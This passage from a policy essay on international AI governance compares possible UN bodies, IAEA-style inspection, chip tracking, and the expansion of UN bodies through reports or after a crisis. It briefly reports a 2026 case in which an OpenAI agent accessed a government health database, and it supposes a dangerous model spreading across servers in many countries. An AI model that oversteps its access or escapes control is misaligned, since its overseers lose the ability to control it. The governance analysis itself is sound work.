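A UN office could grow within the Secretariat, but governments would almost certainly need a treaty to create an agency that could inspect AI developers. Like Guterres, OpenAI's leaders suggested the IAEA as a model. In May 2023 they proposed an international authority to oversee the most advanced AI projects, with powers to inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use. Guterres's advisory group also considered an agency but did not recommend creating one yet. It thought governments might need an institution with monitoring and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious.

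*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues including Bengio, describes four possible international bodies. One would build scientific agreement about risks, another would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a third would widen access to advanced AI, and a fourth would carry out safety research. The UN Panel closely resembles the first, and the institution proposed in September's call would come closer to the second.

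This division matters because the four bodies would threaten governments to different degrees. A scientific report might embarrass a government, whereas an inspector would need access to buildings, computers and commercial secrets. A body that produced good reports might gain a reputation that helped it take on inspections, as Brown argues the IAEA did. But the IAEA already had a legal basis for inspections when its reputation began to grow, and the Panel has none.

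*International Governance of Civilian AI*, another 2023 paper by Trager and colleagues, proposed an organisation that would check whether each country regulates AI to an agreed standard, instead of inspecting companies directly. Member states would write the standard into their own laws and restrict trade in AI products, and the equipment for making them, with countries that failed the check. The proposed organisation is modelled partly on the bodies that audit civil aviation and anti-money-laundering rules.

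The approach would give an international body something like the domestic allies that helped the European Court of Justice. If companies could lose export markets because their government had failed an audit, they would have a reason to press it to comply. But the approach would work only if countries with large markets agreed to enforce it. If the United States refused, other countries would have to decide whether to do without American AI.

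AI models would be harder to inspect than nuclear material, partly because a finished model is a file that people can copy. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, and a country needs large plants to produce them. Instead of tracking models, an AI agency could track the specialised chips that developers use to train the largest ones, since few companies make these chips and big data centres are hard to hide. That would help it detect new training runs, but not copies of existing models.

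Politics would be an even greater obstacle. Nuclear inspections fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, because they have the most advanced developers. The IAEA's growth after 1991 is therefore weak evidence that an AI agency could gain similar powers.

The call's proposal to convene states when models cross a capability threshold would require less. Governments could agree on the thresholds in advance and let an international office announce when a model had reached one. Even this task would give officials some influence, because they would decide which evidence was good enough to trigger a meeting. If the meeting followed automatically from the announcement, no government could prevent it by refusing to vote. The office would still depend on companies or national institutes for the evidence.

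### Applying the checklist

The existing bodies meet some of the conditions that favour expansion, mostly those that favour a larger role in reporting and advice. An agency with verification powers would face more resistance from the start.

| Condition that favours expansion | Existing UN AI bodies | Proposed agency with verification powers |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal takes wide agreement, and governments are divided | Partly; one government cannot close them, but a majority can change their terms | It would depend on the treaty |
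| Controls its own staffing | No; the Assembly appoints the Panel and the Secretariat lends staff | Undecided |
| Outsiders can help without governments' permission | Yes, scientists can share research and donors can contribute | Partly, but companies could withhold access |
| Has broad legal powers | No | Only over countries that accept the treaty |
| Knows things that governments need to know | Yes for countries without AI institutes, much less for the leading powers | Yes, if inspectors get access |
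| A shock changes what governments want | The incidents of 2026 brought meetings and declarations | Governments would probably need a larger shock |
| Officials want a larger role | Guterres did; his successor may not | Probably |
| Powerful governments have little at stake | Yes for general reports, no for binding rules | No |
| Money comes from several sources | The rules allow it, but Zambia saw a shortage | Undecided |

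### Slow growth through reports and services

The UN could expand most easily by becoming useful to countries that cannot test AI themselves. Most governments have nothing like the British institute. In their call, the 20 countries demanded that every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, and China wants the Panel to concentrate on capacity-building. A UN service could therefore attract support from governments that disagree about regulation.

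Such growth might begin with the Panel's annual reports. If ministers and journalists in many countries came to rely on them, governments would start asking follow-up questions, such as whether a particular model was safe for use in hospitals. The digital office could find specialists to answer them, using donors' money at first. After a few years the Assembly might request a service that officials were already providing, as governments did with the World Food Programme.

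Barnett and Finnemore's argument about classification applies here too. The Panel can decide, for example, which events to describe as a loss of control, and other organisations may adopt its definitions. A non-prescriptive report could therefore influence a procurement rule or an incident-reporting law that later uses its categories.

The United States could find this kind of growth hard to stop, because it has no veto in the Assembly. But it could slow it by withholding money and discouraging American companies from sharing information. The Panel can only assess evidence that others produce. If companies secretly gave their most important results to national institutes or their own governments, the Panel's reports might be thorough but out of date.

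The 2027–28 review will also give critics a chance to restrict the Panel. Governments could renew it but narrow its subjects, or fail to agree on members when the present terms end. One country could not block the appointments alone, as it can at the WTO. But a majority could choose cautious experts, and the Panel would then do less even if its written mandate stayed the same.

This is the more likely of the two paths because it requires less of governments. It could make the UN an influential source of information about AI within a decade. It would be much less likely to produce an office with powers of compulsion, since the governments concerned would have to consent to each step from advice to obligation.

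### A jump after a serious incident

A disaster might persuade governments to create within months what they had refused for years. Iraq's secret weapons programme and Chernobyl both had roughly this effect on the IAEA, and the AI incidents of 2026 have tested the idea on a smaller scale. They include the attack on Hugging Face and a case disclosed by Australia's prime minister, in which an OpenAI agent accessed a government database of health statistics.

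Governments reacted quickly. The Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, leaders published their call, and the Paris group made its commitments. But no UN body gained new powers. This suggests that alarm alone is not enough to expand the UN's role while the United States remains opposed. The incidents caused limited damage, however, so governments could still react more strongly to something worse.

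Even if a disaster changed American policy, the UN might not benefit. Suppose the US government rates its options out of ten. Before the disaster, it gives 8 to having no international arrangement, 6 to a bilateral agreement with China and 3 to a UN agency. Afterwards, having no arrangement falls to 2 and a UN agency rises to 5, while the agreement with China stays at 6. The government now prefers cooperation to having no arrangement, but it chooses the agreement with China over the UN agency.

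The UN would do better if the disaster exposed a problem the two powers could not solve alone. If a dangerous model spread across servers in dozens of countries, for instance, the United States and China would need help from many other governments. A UN body could collect reports from all of them and warn countries that had no agreement with either power. Governments might fairly soon accept a duty to report incidents, because it would resemble the accident-reporting convention they signed after Chernobyl and would not require inspections.

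An inspectorate would need more preparation. When Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered, the IAEA already had trained inspectors, legal agreements with many countries and a secretariat that could draft new rules. The UN's AI bodies have no inspectors, and nobody has settled what they would inspect. If officials and sympathetic governments worked out a design beforehand, leaders could adopt it in a crisis. Without a design, leaders would probably turn to organisations that already have technical staff, such as the national institutes.

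The Security Council could act faster than a treaty conference. It created UNSCOM after the Gulf War, and its decisions can bind every member state. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, and neither is likely to allow one that forces inspections on its own laboratories. The Council could more easily act against a smaller country or a criminal group that was using AI dangerously. An inspectorate that began this way might become skilled and respected, yet still have no right to examine the companies building the most advanced models.
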